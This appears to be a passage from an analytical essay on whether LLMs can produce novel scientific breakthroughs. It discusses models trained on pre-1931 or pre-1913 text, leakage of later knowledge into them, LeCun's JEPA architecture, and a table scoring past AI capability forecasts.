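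Zhang (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* that Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried something similar with a model trained on text from before 1900. Hla described observations to the model, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, and often just imitated the language of old texts.

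Hla also gave the model Einstein's elevator thought experiment, which contains much of the jump that Zahavy says LLMs can't make. Even a correct answer would therefore not have refuted that claim.

Old text is also scarce. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a 13-billion-parameter model, the largest of this kind they knew of. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, about 1% of what LeCun says a typical LLM gets. Much of that text is full of scanning errors. In their experiments, models trained on raw machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

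Talkie learned to write a little Python from examples in its context, although its training text is older than digital computers. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. All its correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to an example. This result is modest, but it shows learning from a few examples in a field that was almost certainly missing from the training data.

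Some later text still leaked in, and Talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, traced leaks in their model to library records, which may date a journal by the year it began. Later volumes of old journals therefore got past their filter, and the model learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964.

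Leakage is easy to underestimate in a weak model. By the strict measure, Luo and colleagues' model recalled about one of 1,168 events from after its cutoff, but it also recalled only 6.2% of the earlier events it was supposed to know. If it recalls leaked events equally rarely, its training text covered about 16 of the 1,168 later events.

The model also had little chance to learn physics. Books make up more than 99% of its training text, and Royal Society papers make up 0.13%. All of the text is in English, but Einstein and many of the physicists he was responding to published in German.

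Failures by such models are therefore almost no evidence about whether LLMs can make the jump. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. That model would still be far weaker than the ones that now prove famous theorems. In the meantime, researchers could first test models on easier inventions, such as a 1935 helicopter design that Levine and colleagues mention. If a model can't reinvent that, its failure to find general relativity isn't evidence about whether LLMs can make such jumps.

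### Discoveries that a strong model can't know about

Researchers could instead use a strong modern model and hide the answer from it. But telling the model to pretend it is 1911 doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out.

Disguising the problem works better, but not always. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which an open model had to pick which of two rival explanations was a reinterpretation of existing theory. It was right 87% of the time when it saw the real names and 48% of the time when it didn't, so it had apparently been recognizing the history. The exception was relativity, which the model got right every time even without the names because the formula is recognizable, so relativity is a poor choice for a disguised test.

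It is safer to use discoveries made after the model's training ended, as Epoch AI did with a recent training method. *Reconstruction* (2026) describes a broader version, in which a model reads the titles and abstracts of the works a paper cites and has to work out the paper's main idea. It reports results separately for papers that appeared before and after each model's training cutoff. But the reference list is a strong hint, because researchers choose what to cite with their idea in mind. Adding papers from the same field that they didn't cite would weaken the hint.

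A test could use an invented universe, whose laws can't be in an LLM's training data. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues came close to such a test when they gave a model of orbital mechanics many simulated solar systems that followed Newton's laws. According to Zhang, the model produced different, incorrect laws of gravity for different systems. Newton's law is in textbooks, so a test of LLMs would need a newly invented law, and the LLM should be able to request experiments.

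In all these tests, the model should commit to one answer before an expert sees its output, so that the expert can't select the best answer for it. Specialists should attempt the same problems using the same papers. Zahavy's claim would be false if a model proposed a new principle that the question didn't contain. If strong models kept missing discoveries that the specialists often made, the optimists would have to explain why.

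### LLMs against LeCun's design

Anyone who predicts that another design will replace LLMs should expect it to do better with the same data and computing power, at least eventually. LeCun's candidate is JEPA, short for joint-embedding predictive architecture. It learns from pairs such as one moment of a video, x, and the next, y. A network called an encoder turns each into a list of numbers, s(x) and s(y). A second network, the predictor, estimates s(y) from s(x) and the action taken, a. Training reduces the error

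‖predictor(s(x), a) − s(y)‖².

The encoder can leave out details that are hard to predict, but it could also leave out everything. If it produced the same numbers for every scene, the predictions would be perfect but useless, a failure researchers call collapse. One way to prevent this is to add a penalty when the numbers vary too little between scenes.

To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal, then searches for the actions whose predicted result is closest to it. Meta tested this in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, while LeCun still worked there. The model learned from over a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot recordings, and could then pick up and place objects with robot arms in laboratories absent from its training data. This shows that a JEPA can plan simple movements after little training on robot data, but not that one could write software or prove theorems.

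LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion, according to Brown University's account of his April lecture, which mentions no results from the company. LeCun said in the lecture that "at the very best" we might be convinced within five years that we are on a good path toward human-level intelligence. On that schedule, the lack of a rival to LLMs before 2031 would not be evidence against his view.

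Researchers can compare the designs sooner than that. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie with the same architecture and computing power but on web text, so that only the data differed. To test LeCun's prediction, researchers could vary the design instead, training a JEPA and a token predictor on the same video, text and robot recordings with equal computing power, then comparing how well they plan actions in unfamiliar places.

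Researchers would need to repeat the comparison at several sizes. Suppose the JEPA starts with twice the error rate, but its error rate halves with each tenfold increase in computing power, while the token predictor's falls by a third. The JEPA would overtake it once both had about 260 times as much computing power, so a single small experiment would wrongly suggest that the token predictor is better. If JEPAs neither start ahead nor improve faster on physical planning, where LeCun expects the biggest advantage, that would count against his prediction. If they do pull ahead, LLMs could still use them as tools, so LeCun would also have to show that the combined system is worse than his own design.

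### Which forecasts came true?

Past forecasts are evidence too, but it is easy to pick only the embarrassing ones. The table therefore includes only forecasts or projected trends that were published before the outcome, concern something observable, and can be scored at least provisionally by December 2026. This still isn't a random sample, because people remember striking failures better than dull successes.

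LeCun's entry comes from a January 2022 interview with Lex Fridman, in which he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Cotra's two forecasts come from her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). Her January forecast of 24 hours had a 60% range of about 15 to 40 hours.

| Forecast | Made in | Outcome so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
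| LLMs will never learn that an object moves with the table it is on (LeCun) | 2022 | Wrong by 2023 |
| 50% horizon doubles every seven months, implying about 7 hours by November 2026 (trend found by Kwa and colleagues) | 2025 | 27 hours; too slow |
| 80% horizon of about 20 hours by fall 2026 (AI 2027 scenario, inferred from Naam's ratios) | 2025 | Probably 2–7 hours; too fast |
| 80% horizon reaches a given length about a year after the 50% horizon (Ord) | 2025 | Roughly right for one hour |
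| 50% horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026 (Cotra) | January 2026 | 27 hours in November; about right |
| 50% horizon of over 100 hours at the end of 2026 (Cotra's revision) | Early 2026 | Probably too fast |
| People will keep using fewer actions than AI on ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize) | 2026 | Wrong by September |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis around 2035 (forecasters) | November 2026 | Proved a week later |

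LeCun's example was weak because models needed only more text and training to get it right. The interview also put that exact example into writing, so models could have memorized the answer, but they can also answer many variations of it.

Ord's success was partly luck. He assumed that horizons double every seven months and that the 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon. Together these imply that the 80% horizon reaches a given length 11 or 12 months after the 50% horizon does. The 50% horizon reached about an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, and the 80% horizon reached that length with Claude Opus 4.6 a year later. But horizons had grown faster than he assumed and the gap between them was wider, so the two errors roughly canceled out.

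Cotra's revision made her forecast less accurate. After seeing Opus 4.6's results, she guessed over 100 hours, but at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, 27 hours in late November would grow to only about 35 by the end of December. The comparison is not exact because METR has changed its tasks since she made that guess.

The table omits one of Marcus's bets because it runs until the end of 2027. In December 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten listed tasks by then. The tasks include learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours, turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, and making Nobel-caliber discoveries.
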